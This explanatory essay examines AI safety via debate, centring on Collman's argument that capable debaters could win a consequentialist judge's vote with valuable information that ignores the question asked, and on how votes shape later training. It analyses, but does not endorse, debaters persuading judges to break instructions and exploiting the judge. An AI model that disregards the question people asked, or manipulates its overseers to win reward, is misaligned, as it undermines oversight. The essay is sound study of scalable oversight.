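# Do judges in AI debate have a reason to reward the more informative answer?

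## What does the judge decide in an AI debate?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions when the people training them cannot easily check the answers. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue over their answers in front of a judge. The judge names a winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise systems that know more, or can work out more, than they do.

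The 2018 paper contained one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. Researchers have since begun to train language models by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts replace human ratings. It leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which no automatic check can score, for future work. Debaters that learn to exploit the judge remain an unsolved problem, according to the survey of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

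A judge in an AI debate reads both answers regardless of which one wins, so it isn't obvious what the judge would gain by voting for the more informative one. That depends on what the vote does and what the judge wants from it.

### The game

Irving and colleagues start from the limits of human feedback. People can show a machine how to label an image, but they can't show a strangely shaped robot how to do a backflip, though they can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Harder tasks produce answers with flaws that people would never spot unaided. One could train a second system to point out the flaws, but its criticisms may also be wrong, so someone would have to check those too, and so on. In a debate, two AI systems answer each other's criticisms until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to check. The paper compares this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a single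 move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play the game out and then count the score.

The basic version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question, *q*.
2. Each states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
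5. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

Debaters are rewarded only for winning the judge's vote, so being right or helpful benefits them only if it helps them win. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing its own strategy alone. They hope to get close to such an equilibrium by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, since both can run on the same learned parameters.

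A mathematical example shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number for primality. One debater, Alice, states the total for the whole range and for its lower half, and the judge gets the total for the upper half by subtraction. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice's original total is true, Bob has no way to win. The paper shows more generally that a judge limited to polynomial-time computation could settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE if the debaters play optimally, whereas a judge who checks answers directly can settle only problems in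 NP, which researchers believe is a much smaller class.

The paper offers this as an analogy and says it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge. In OpenAI's short public summary of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving compare the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses, and concede that people may turn out to be poor judges who believe what they want to believe. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell suggested that debate might amplify whatever ability the judge has, so that it works above some threshold of ability and fails below it.

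The paper's everyday example is "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service. Alice also can't win by switching her answer to Hawaii, because Bob had a sufficient reply to Alaska and should win.

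The judge hears only one of the many lines of argument the debaters could have pursued, such as beaches, cost or jet lag. Irving and Askell explain that one line can be enough because a debater that is good at predicting which arguments will win, and still loses with the one it chose, would probably have lost with the others too.

Every answer in this example is a destination, and the paper assumes a judge who can rank pairs of them. For such a judge, there is no difference between an answer that fits the question and an answer worth having.

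### Reward and selection

The judge's vote rewards a debater and selects an answer. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model these as two steps. First, the debaters receive utilities, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that sum to zero. Then the answer of the debater with the higher utility becomes the outcome of the debate. Kovařík and Carey grade the debate by how far this answer is from the truth. They add that designers could separate selection from reward, for instance by letting the judge throw out a debate that looks suspicious.

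During training, the judge's verdict matters mainly because it determines the reward. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe the winning answer, because a win is evidence only if the losing side raised the criticisms worth raising. But rewarding wins over a long period, she said, should produce a model that gives correct answers. People don't have to judge most of the debates, because developers can train another model to imitate human verdicts and use it as the judge.

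Irving and colleagues note that after training, the process can stop at the end of the second step, when the debaters have given their answers. A user then asks a question and gets an answer without a debate or a vote. If an operator keeps running debates and passes only the winning answer to users, the judge's vote determines which answer they read.

### Useful, or responsive to the question?

The 2018 paper's sample instruction to a human judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Irving and Askell have the judge pick the debater who gave "the most true, useful information", and they allow ties. Neither wording mentions the question, so "useful" could mean useful as an answer to it or useful to know.

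Joe Collman's post *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* uses a question for which these readings differ: "What is 2 + 2?" A direct answer responds to the question and adds nothing else, so here it is "4". An informative answer gives the judge more valuable information than the direct answer does, whether or not it also answers the question. Collman's example begins "4, and by the way" and then describes something people could do at once to make a global catastrophe less likely. A question-ignoring answer is an informative answer that does not respond to the question at all, such as Collman's example without the "4".

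Collman supposes a cap on the length of answers, so a debater can't always satisfy everyone by putting the direct answer before the plan. Any space used to answer the question leaves less for the plan. An answer like "4" takes almost no space, but some questions need a page.

If the plan is sound, it beats "4" when the judge is told to reward the most useful true thing. "4" wins under the instruction Collman imagines, which is to select the response that best answers the question. The 2018 paper does not settle which instruction was intended, and some passages count against a strict reading. They would have the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They would also let the judge punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, to discourage that behaviour, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. The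 paper also warns that the behaviour of debaters who play well but not perfectly will depend critically on the judge and the instructions.

The ambiguity matters much less when debaters can only argue for yes or no, as in one of the setups described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the original game, debaters can answer with any sentence of moderate length.

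### The judge as a rule and the judge as an agent

An instruction settles the matter only if the judge follows it. Kovařík and Carey avoid this difficulty by not counting the judge as a player. In a footnote, they propose treating the judge as a parameter of the game. This parameter fixes the answers and arguments that debaters may give, when the debate ends, the fact that the judge checks, and how the reward is split.

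Their simplest model, which they call feature debate, makes this concrete. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1. The debaters give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ and then take turns revealing facts, and the judge arrives at an estimate *f* of the true value. Debater 1 receives

*u*₁ = |*f* − *a*₂| − |*f* − *a*₁|

and debater 2 receives the negative of that. If the estimate is 0.7 and the answers were 0.6 and 0.2, debater 1 receives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A plan for averting catastrophe is not a number between 0 and 1, so no debater may offer it, and the formula has no term for the value of anything else that the judge might learn. The general model is hardly more welcoming. For many kinds of question, Kovařík and Carey suggest, an invalid answer should count as exactly as bad as a false one.

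Irving and colleagues used the same kind of judge in their handwritten-digit experiment. They trained an image classifier to recognise digits from a few pixels and then froze it. Two debaters who could see the whole image each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The debater whose digit the classifier scored higher won, so the judge could not reward a claim for being more interesting. An honest debater won 88.9% of the time, while the classifier alone, given six random pixels, was right 59.4% of the time.

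When the judge is a fixed voting rule, we can ask how debaters will behave under it and which rule a designer should pick. Good debaters will give whichever kind of answer the rule favours, direct or informative. But the judge has no reasons for applying the rule, just as the scoring system in Go has none. The same is true of a flawed judge. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling bias as a mistaken prior belief, which changes a number in the rule, but the rule is still fixed.

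People who judge debates have their own aims, and Collman's argument takes these into account. On this view, a judge who cares about consequences is always answering an unstated question about which verdict would be best by the judge's own values. The instruction is then one consideration among several, and Collman argues that capable debaters could often persuade such a judge to choose an answer that ignores the question. Replacing the judge with a model that predicts human verdicts would not remove these aims, because the model learns from verdicts that the aims have shaped.

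A judge of this kind can be certain that "4" is the better answer to the question and still vote for the plan, because believing that an answer is better is separate from deciding that it should win. But a judge who acts for reasons needs a reason to vote for the plan, and by the time of the vote the judge has already read it.

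## Why might a judge vote for an answer that ignores the question?

Joe Collman's LessWrong post *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021) argues that a judge who cares about consequences will vote for whichever answer does the most good, and that with very capable debaters this will seldom be the one that responds to the question. He calls this the question-ignoring argument. Like abramdemski in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Collman began by wondering what to tell the judge, but he came to think it mattered more how the debaters could persuade the judge to act.

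He is more than 99% confident that answers that ignore the question are a problem for optimal play when the judge is a human consequentialist, someone who chooses acts by their consequences. He is less sure that the problem matters in practice, and puts a 70% probability on his not having missed a trivial fix and people not being able to safely ignore the problem.

### From the instruction to the vote

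Even a judge who votes based on consequences usually has good reason to pick the best answer to the question, because people set up the debate to get questions answered. But the judge has reason to vote for a different answer when disobeying the instruction to pick the best one would do more good than harm.

Let B be the value to the judge of receiving an informative answer instead of a direct one, and let c be the downside for the judge of voting against the instruction to pick the best direct answer. This downside might include a bad conscience, or the worry that developers will end up with a system that no longer answers questions. The argument holds even if c is large, provided c has some limit that a large enough B can exceed.

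Collman then argues that, with optimal play, B is always large. Debaters that good would always have something hugely valuable to tell people, and the sooner people heard it the better. There is also no reason to expect the most valuable thing they could say to have much to do with the question, which covers only one of the many topics they know about.

In his "2 + 2" example, Alice answers "4" and Bob offers only the plan. The plan would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss), resolve many coordination problems and bring aligned AI closer. Bob also argues convincingly that a vote for him would be best for the world by the judge's own values.

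Bob needs that argument because the judge has the plan whichever way the vote goes. Collman accepts this and bases the case for voting on the answers that debaters will give later, so B has to come from those answers.

The argument doesn't depend on this particular plan. Collman says that a direct answer won't win if debaters can find any convincing case for choosing something else. Someone who wants to rely on debate to answer questions must therefore be confident that for most questions no such case exists, which is much harder than finding fault with Bob's case.

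### The limit on length

Collman caps the length of an answer at *k* bits. The judge's unstated question then becomes which *k*-bit answer would improve the world most if selected.

Take a limit of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits at eight bits per character. "4" uses 8 bits and leaves 7,992 for the plan. A question that needs 600 characters of explanation leaves only 400. If *D*(*k* − *x*) is the value of a direct answer of *k* − *x* bits, and *I*(*x*) is the value of *x* bits of other information, the debater wants the *x* that maximises

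*D*(*k* − *x*) + *I*(*x*).

A debater should keep moving space from the direct answer to the other information as long as the space is worth more there. Collman guesses that optimal debaters would end up at *x* = *k* for most questions, leaving no space for the direct answer.

He allows one exception. The question supplies some context, so Bob could write "4" where he would otherwise need "2 + 2 = 4". Information related to the question therefore takes less space to convey, and some of it may be worth including only for that reason.

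But the limit gives Bob very little reason to leave out "4". In most versions of debate, as Collman remarks in the comments under his post, both debaters have the same information to offer. Alice can therefore write "4" and follow it with Bob's plan, shortened by one character. The judge can then reward the plan without breaking the instruction, and has reason to break it for Bob only if his one extra character is worth more than c. So when the question is a sum, an answer that includes both seems more likely to win, at least until debaters are so good that a single character matters that much. Debaters are more likely to drop the direct answer when it would take up half the page.

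Some versions of debate barely limit the answer's length. Irving and colleagues consider requests such as a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing (a central bank's large-scale purchases of bonds). Each debater would settle on a whole document at the start and show the judge only small parts of it. A document that long could include both a direct answer and several plans. The judge's reading time is still limited, and Collman applies the same reasoning to it. With each statement, a debater can either support what it has already said or add something new and valuable. He expects optimal debaters to fill the transcript with hugely valuable claims, supporting each one only until another claim would be worth more than further support.

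### A gradual slide

Training by gradient descent changes a model through many small adjustments, each of which must slightly improve its reward. If debaters could get from "4" to Bob's plan only in one large step, training might never get them there. Collman thinks a large step isn't necessary, because a debater can replace the direct answer with other information one bit at a time. When a commenter objected that gradient descent works on a model's parameters and not on the bits of its answers, Collman agreed and said he had only wanted to check whether a smooth path exists. He doubts that training would follow this exact path.

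As debaters improve, he expects them to clarify the question, then adjust it, generalise it, extend it, append other material to the answer and finally ignore the question, with stronger supporting arguments at each stage. Most judges would welcome the clarification, and many would welcome a useful addition. A judge who would have rejected Bob's plan on the first day might never see an answer that was clearly the one to reject.

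At the end of this process, developers can't get different training data by asking different questions, because the answers no longer depend on the questions. The answers would still vary because, as Collman notes, debaters that know what they have already told people will usually have a new most valuable thing to say, unless people still haven't acted on a message that they must do something now.

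### How capable would the debaters have to be?

"Optimal play" can mean the best play possible with perfect knowledge and unlimited model size and computing power, or the best use of whatever knowledge, size and computing power a system has. Collman finds his argument clearer for unlimited debaters than for limited ones. He is much less sure about debaters that are highly capable but don't play optimally, which will include any debater that developers train in practice.

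Collman estimates when the problem would begin by a system's level of ability and gives no date. For some judges, he expects it soon after a system becomes useful for answering general questions, specifically once it is better than its users at answering "What question is most useful to ask next?" From then on, the system will often know something more useful than the direct answer, and that information only has to be useful enough to outweigh what the judge sees as the harm of breaking the rules (B > c in the notation above). Collman calls this estimate vague and says it depends heavily on the judge. He can imagine narrow systems for which the problem would not arise in practice for a long time. He thinks it unlikely that people could get all the work they need out of debate before the problem appears, but he bases this on intuition and asks for a strong argument to the contrary.

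Debaters who are better than the users at choosing questions also won't necessarily win votes by ignoring the question if answers must be short. A commenter under Collman's post suggested that debaters with very little space couldn't convey a complex new plan, and could at most hint at something the reader had nearly worked out, such as "renormalize the vector, then differentiate". The commenter thought that judges might well follow the rules in that case. Such a hint is valuable mainly to someone already working on the problem, who has probably asked about it.

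### Why true beliefs don't prevent it

Many objections to debate concern judges who come to believe something false. Collman instead claims that most questions would go unanswered even if debate worked as intended, so that the judge believed only true statements and heard a balanced case.

The judge can believe that "4" is the better answer and still not name it the winner. If the judge also correctly believes that a vote for Bob would have better consequences than a vote for Alice, the judge can vote for Bob without making a mistake about arithmetic.

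So the central hope of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, doesn't help here, because Bob hasn't told a lie for Alice to refute. She can say that he didn't answer the question, but the judge already knows that. She can still dispute whether the vote would have the good effects he promises, or argue that the judge ought to follow instructions anyway, but then they are no longer debating 2 + 2.

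### Why not ask for it later?

The judge could vote for "4" and let someone ask about existential risk afterwards. If the debaters know something useful, people can probably get it from them within hours, days or weeks by asking a suitable question through a carefully planned process. This would avoid teaching the system to ignore questions. Collman raises this objection himself.

Collman replies that delay loses an enormous amount. By his own very rough estimate, which he invites readers to correct, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars a second permanently out of humanity's reach. Allowing for a significant chance that humanity is alone, he conservatively counts this as 10²⁰ possible lives lost each second. Delay in reducing existential risk loses far more, because extinction would lose all the stars at once. He puts the expected loss from each wasted second at a thousand stars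 for a wild optimist, but his own guess is nearer ten million, or 864 billion stars a day. Collman doesn't recommend reckless haste, but he thinks that speed does matter and that a capable debater could therefore persuade a judge of this.

These figures give what is lost when the whole world does nothing about existential risk for one second. A vote for "4" has a much smaller effect. To calculate that loss, one would have to multiply the figures by the share of the risk that the information could remove and by the chance that a vote for Bob would bring the information sooner. Collman estimates neither. The vote doesn't delay the plan in the example, because the judge has just read it. It could only delay later plans.

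People could also keep the delay very short by asking, in the next debate, "What is the most valuable thing you could tell us?" Bob's plan directly answers that question, so a judge could vote for it without breaking any rule. This works only if people think to ask, and they get one plan each time. But asking takes no special insight into what the debaters know, so even users who are worse than the system at choosing questions can do it.

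A more cautious judge might argue that keeping to the rules will produce a safer and more flexible system, and that this is the best way to reduce existential risk. Collman finds it hard to see how "4" could then beat a suggestion for making debate safer or for approaching existential risk more carefully. A debater could offer such a suggestion and still leave the sum unanswered. This is a good reply to a judge who cares only about the content of the winning answer. It is weaker against one who wants the system to learn to answer what people ask, since rewarding a safety suggestion in response to a sum teaches it the opposite.

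### The weakest premises

The claim that the most valuable information rarely depends on the question is less convincing for questions that people have chosen with care than for "What is 2 + 2?", which nobody needs a superhuman system to answer. If a health minister asks how to stop an outbreak, the most valuable thing the debaters know may well be about the outbreak. An unlimited debater could always do at least as well by searching everything it knows as by searching one topic, but the improvement may not be larger than c, and good questions make B smaller.

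The premise that the stakes are always high is one of the two weakest for debaters that people can build, though it is hard to deny for debaters with unlimited knowledge. A real debater would need to know something of great value on the day of the debate, fit it into the space allowed, and make the case for it to a judge who can't check it directly. Some debaters may manage this in some debates, but Collman offers only his intuition that it would be usual soon after a system becomes useful.

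The premise about the judge's motives is too strong if it means that judges always vote on consequences. An examiner who finds a brilliant business plan in a mathematics exam still marks the mathematics. Collman accepts that judges differ, but expects almost all of them to vote for an answer that ignores the question if the debaters are capable enough. He had written that it was probably undesirable for debate to work this way, and one reader asked whether a rational judge wouldn't know this and refuse. Collman replied that a judge can think it undesirable in general and still believe, perhaps wrongly, that the present case is an exception. He added that if well-behaved systems sometimes ignore the question, ignoring it is no longer strong evidence that a system has gone wrong.

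Several debate experiments leave this premise untested. They ask the judge only about correctness, so they don't show what a judge would do if offered something better than a correct answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) assigned each debater an answer to defend and rewarded judges for reporting the probability that each answer was the one the question's writer had marked as correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones in fields where researchers can verify them. In one protocol from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the prompt tells the judge model to decide based only on whether Alice's original answer is correct, so a plan for saving the world that didn't answer the question would lose to any objection. Collman thought his argument might be testable,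 and asked readers for experiments that wouldn't assume the conclusion.

The other weak premise is that the plan's value gives the judge a reason to vote for Bob. The judge can value the plan, act on it and want more like it, but this gives the judge a reason to name Bob the winner only if doing so makes more such plans likely.

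## If the judge has read both answers, what does the vote still change?

Two commenters on *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* point out that a judge can benefit from an answer without voting for it. One writes that in the standard setup, a person can use both answers however they like, whichever one they select as correct. Bob's plan may be far more useful than "4", but that gives the judge no "direct" incentive to vote for it. This commenter would probably select "4" and still be very interested in the plan. The other commenter asks what incentive the judge has to pick the more useful answer when both will still be available after the vote.

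This visibility objection grants that the plan is as valuable as Bob claims, so Collman can't answer it by imagining a better plan. He doesn't try to do so. His reply to the first comment begins "Yes, agreed", and his case for voting for Bob depends on later answers.

The second commenter had assumed that training was over and that the debaters were already playing optimally. On that assumption, each debate is one-shot (its result affects no later debate), and Collman mostly accepts the objection. If the only convincing arguments for ignoring the question concern the training signal (how a vote changes the debaters' parameters and therefore their later answers), he would expect debaters who know that training has stopped to go back to answering the question.

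### What the judge gains and loses by a vote

The judge's payoff from voting for answer *j* is

*V* + *O*(*j*) + *F*(*j*), less *c* if *j* departs from the instruction.

*V* is the value of everything the judge has read. It does not depend on *j* because the judge has read the same things whoever wins. *O*(*j*) is the value of the released output, which is the winning answer that an operator passes on to users who do not see the losing one. *F*(*j*) is the effect of the vote on later debates, either by training the debaters or by changing what they expect of the judge.

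The term *c* should exclude any worry that the system will stop answering questions. That worry is about later debates, so it belongs in *F*, and including it in *c* as well would count it twice. That leaves *c* with the judge's discomfort at disobeying, the risk of losing the job, and any lost pay. For example, a judge in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could expect to earn less for knowingly backing the wrong answer.

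Subtracting the payoff for "4" from the payoff for the plan shows that the judge should vote for the plan only if

[*O*(plan) − *O*("4")] + [*F*(plan) − *F*("4")] > *c*.

*V* has cancelled out, which also corrects the simpler test, B > *c*. The judge in this debate gets B, the extra value of an informative answer, just by reading. B can affect the vote only to the extent that a win for Bob brings the plan to people who would otherwise miss it, or leads debaters to produce more such plans.

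Suppose that "4" is worth 1 to the judge, and that *F* is zero throughout.

| Value of the plan to the judge | *c* | What release adds | Payoff from voting for "4" | Payoff from voting for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | nothing | 1,001 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | nothing | 1,000,001 | 999,999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | nothing | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 for "4", 50 for the plan | 1,002 | 1,049 |

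Even if the plan were a thousand times more valuable, it would still be exactly 2 behind the direct answer. When release adds nothing, the gap is always *c*, so the direct answer is ahead whenever *c* is positive. If *c* = 0, the judge is indifferent, and habit or a persuasive debater could decide the vote.

The visibility objection removes one reason to vote for the plan, but it provides no reason to vote for "4". That reason comes from the instruction, and a different instruction would reverse it. Under the sample wording from Irving and colleagues, the win goes to whoever said the most useful true thing, so a judge would have to vote for the plan to obey. When *O* and *F* are zero, the judge has nothing else at stake, and even a slight dislike of disobeying is enough to make it follow whichever instruction it was given.

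### When only the winner reaches users

The objection assumes that the people who could use the losing answer have seen it. The judge has, but users may not have.

During training, nobody needs to show the winning answers to anyone, and one rule Collman considers would have developers discard them. After training, there may be no vote. *O* matters when an operator keeps running debates after training, or releases winning answers while training continues.

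Suppose a town information service posts the winning answer to each question on its website. Someone asks when the library opens. Alice answers "Nine o'clock". Bob answers that the water treatment plant has failed and that everyone should boil their tap water today. The judge lives in another town and learns about the water whichever way the vote goes, but the 5,000 people who will read the website learn about it only if Bob wins. If one in a hundred of them would otherwise fall ill, Bob's win prevents 50 illnesses. The judge therefore has a strong reason to vote for Bob, even if no debater ever learns the result.

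Collman's plan for reducing existential risk would be worth far more than a notice about tap water, but *O* may be much smaller for the plan. The person who asked for 2 + 2 doesn't have to be the one who acts on it. If the judge can send the plan to the few people able to carry it out, publishing it as the answer to 2 + 2 adds very little. The water notice is valuable only if it reaches the people who drink the water.

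The judge might be able to warn the town another way, such as by calling its health office. Voting for Alice and making the call would give readers both the opening time and the warning. The judge should then vote for Bob only if the call would cost the judge more than *c* plus the value of the opening time to readers. If the call costs 5, *c* is 2 and the opening time is worth 1, the judge should vote for Bob. If the call costs 2, the judge should vote for Alice and make the call. The number of illnesses doesn't affect this comparison because both options prevent them, assuming the health office is as good at reaching people as the website.

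An operator might forbid judges to pass on what they read, perhaps because some losing answers could be dangerous. That would make it much harder for a judge to share something urgent from a losing answer, so a conscientious judge would have more reason to break the voting instruction.

### When the judge has read only part of each answer

When an answer is as long as the summary of quantitative easing, the judge reads only the parts the debaters reveal, and each debater can reveal parts of either answer. If the judge sees three pages from each of two 100-page reports, *V* covers those six pages. The other 97 pages of the winning report count towards *O*, provided the losing report stays hidden.

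The operator could hand over both reports afterwards, which would restore the visibility objection except for the time it takes to read the second one. But if Bob is misaligned and has written something that would have bad consequences, Irving and colleagues want Alice to be able to warn the judge while most of Bob's answer is still hidden. Releasing the losing report would remove that protection. So designers of this version of debate have a safety reason to keep *O* large, which also preserves the judge's reason to vote for whichever report seems more valuable, even if it isn't the one the question asked for.

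The judge now has to base the vote on pages that nobody has shown them. Bob might claim that page 60 of his report describes a cheap treatment for malaria. Alice can reveal the page if his claim is false, and Bob can reveal it if his claim is true. But once the judge has read about the treatment, it is part of *V* and no longer a reason to vote for Bob. When debaters prove a report's value by showing its best pages, less of that value depends on the vote.

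### When the answer is an action

Debaters can also argue about which action a system should take. For a system that operates a robot, Irving and colleagues propose one debate for each action, because the debaters can't work out the next action until the robot has taken the previous one. Even after the judge has read both answers, the vote still determines what the robot does.

Suppose the question is what a kitchen robot's next step should be in setting the table. Alice proposes laying the forks, and Bob proposes turning off a gas ring that someone has left on. A judge standing in the kitchen can vote for the forks and turn off the gas by hand. A judge in another building can get the gas turned off at once only by voting for Bob. Even then, the vote may decide only the order of the two actions. If the robot will reach its next debate in five seconds, and Bob will make the same proposal again,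 *O* is the value of turning off the gas five seconds earlier. *O* is much larger if the robot can take only one action, or if turning off the gas can't wait.

Kovařík and Carey's example questions include which restaurant to visit for dinner today and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. These questions ask which action is best, so the better action is also the better answer, and the judge loses no *c* by choosing it, even though a person eats only one dinner and a government can't adopt two incompatible policies. The vote doesn't bind the diner either. Someone who votes for the Italian restaurant can still go to the Thai one, unless the system books the table as soon as the judge names the winner.

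*O* and *c* conflict only when the question doesn't cover the best available action, as with the gas ring. This should be less common when people ask "What should we do?" than when they ask for help with a task they have already chosen.

### Paying for information one already has

The visibility objection closely resembles a problem economists know from the market for ideas. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and that by then they have acquired it without paying. If an inventor tells a factory about a cheaper way of making dye, the factory can use it without paying, but if the inventor keeps the process secret, the factory doesn't know what it would be buying. A patent helps by letting the inventor describe the process and still charge for its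 use.

In a debate, Bob is like someone selling an unpatented idea who has to reveal it before the buyer pays. He has to put the plan in his answer before the judge votes, so the judge can use the plan and still vote for Alice.

A debater can also ask for a reward before giving the information. Collman considers a version of this for debates that divide an argument into a tree of smaller disputes. A debater might offer the judge valuable information in one branch in return for a win in another. He doubts that this would work in the setups he has seen. The debaters usually have the same information to offer, so the judge doesn't need to make a deal with either one in particular. The deal also requires a judge who can give rewards before the debate ends, and if that judge can later outweigh an early reward with a larger one, the early reward isn't a binding commitment.

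The comparison with Arrow's buyer has a weakness, though. A factory that refuses to pay the inventor keeps its money, but a judge gains nothing comparable by refusing to vote for Bob.

### A prize that somebody has to win

James Malcomson examined payments of this second kind in *Work Incentives, Hierarchy, and Internal Labor Markets* (1984). He asked how a firm can reward good work when it can see how well people worked but a court can't. If the firm promises each of two workers a £10,000 bonus for good work, it can save £10,000 by later claiming that one of them worked badly. The workers can foresee this, so the promise does little to motivate them.

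The firm can instead promise that exactly one of the two workers will get £10,000, perhaps as the higher wage that comes with a promotion. A court can check whether the firm paid the prize, even if it can't check who deserved it. The firm spends £10,000 whichever worker it chooses, so it gains nothing by passing over the better one.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so it has a prize of the same kind, and none of that prize comes from the judge. If the rules allow a tie, a tie divides the prize between the debaters and returns none of it to the judge. So when *c* = 0, Malcomson's tournament is the better comparison, and a judge who wants to reward Bob for the plan loses nothing by doing so.

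A judge who loses nothing by rewarding the more informative answer still needs a reason to do so. Once the work is done, Malcomson's firm is indifferent between the two workers, just as the judge in the third row of the table is indifferent between the two answers. The tournament lets the firm keep its promise at no cost, but its reason for keeping it is that people work harder when they expect the better worker to win. For a debate judge, that kind of incentive effect would come under *F*.

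A positive *c* gives the judge a reason to vote against Bob. Suppose that promoting the better worker would cost the firm an extra £500, because that worker would have to move to another city. If nobody's future effort depends on the decision, the firm does better to promote the other worker and save the £500. An instruction to pick the best direct answer has a similar effect on the judge, because voting for Bob then carries a penalty of *c*. The judge has already read Bob's answer, so voting for him provides no further information. In a one-shot debate with no released output, the judge therefore has no more reason to accept the penalty than Arrow's buyer has to pay £1 for a process that the inventor has already explained.

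The penalty *c* applies only to some informative answers. Alice could write "4" and then add Bob's plan. If the instruction is to select the response that best answers the question, a judge can prefer her answer to a bare "4" without disobeying, unless they read the instruction so strictly that any addition counts against it. So *c* is zero when the judge chooses between those two answers, but positive when the choice is between a bare "4" and Bob's plan on its own, even though the plan offers the same extra information. When a direct answer is too long to leave room for the plan, the judge has to weigh *c* against whatever the vote will do for users or for later debates.

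## How does a vote during training change later answers?

Collman responds to the visibility objection by arguing that a vote trains the debaters. The judge has already read both answers in the current debate, but the vote can change the answers debaters give later, which the judge has not seen.

In the comments under *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, he illustrates this with a burning building that has the question writers, the judge and the debaters inside. The building may also be about to fall off a cliff, and enraged elephants may stampede through it. The people inside either don't know about most of these dangers or are ignoring them, and they have just asked, "What time should we have lunch?" This time Alice gives the informative answer by reporting the fire and persuading the judge that it and many other serious threats are real. Bob answers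 that one o'clock would be best.

Collman's judge reasons that the policy that led Alice to report the fire is the one most likely to point out other threats later. A vote for her encourages urgent, life-saving information and discourages wasting time on trivial questions. The judge could also vote for her without considering later answers, simply because a fire obviously matters more than lunch. Collman thinks that judges who would vote for the lunch answer, "one o'clock", are very rare, if they exist at all, and that their values shouldn't have much influence.

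The argument depends on the dangers other than the fire. The judge already knows about the fire and can escape it no matter who wins, so the warning about it counts toward *V*, the value of what the judge has already read. If the fire were the only danger these people would ever face, a vote for Alice would gain them nothing.

Alice doesn't need to foresee any of this. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did when it won, whatever its reasons. She may have mentioned the fire only to win this debate, or through chance variation in her output. One commenter under Collman's post points out that in a truly myopic debate neither system is trying to have a long-term effect. The vote still has one, because the developers use it to adjust the parameters. If debaters anticipate how the judge will vote, the judge would have a separate reason to vote for Alice.

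### A small model

Suppose both debaters are copies of one policy, as in the self-play that Irving and colleagues proposed. Each copy gives an informative answer with probability *p* and a direct answer otherwise. When they give different kinds of answer, the judge picks the informative one with probability *q*. When they give the same kind, each wins half the time.

A copy that gives an informative answer wins with probability

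*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*q*.

A copy that gives a direct answer wins with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)/2.

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives *q* − 1/2, which doesn't depend on *p*. So if judges prefer the fire report nine times in ten, reporting the fire raises a copy's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, whether almost every copy reports fires or almost none does.

Training by policy gradient adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the choice of answer, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so the expected update to θ is proportional to

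*p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − 1/2).

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) comes from how often the two copies give different kinds of answer. A win scores +1 and a loss −1. When both copies report the fire, the winner's update makes such reports more likely and the loser's makes them less likely by the same amount, so the two cancel. When one copy reports the fire and the other suggests one o'clock, both updates make the winner's kind of answer more likely. The copies learn which kind to give only from debates where their answers differ in this way, which are a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the total.

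The direction of training therefore depends on whether *q* is above or below 1/2. With enough training, a judge who picks the informative answer 60% of the time will get informative answers nearly always, while one who picks it 40% of the time will get them almost never.

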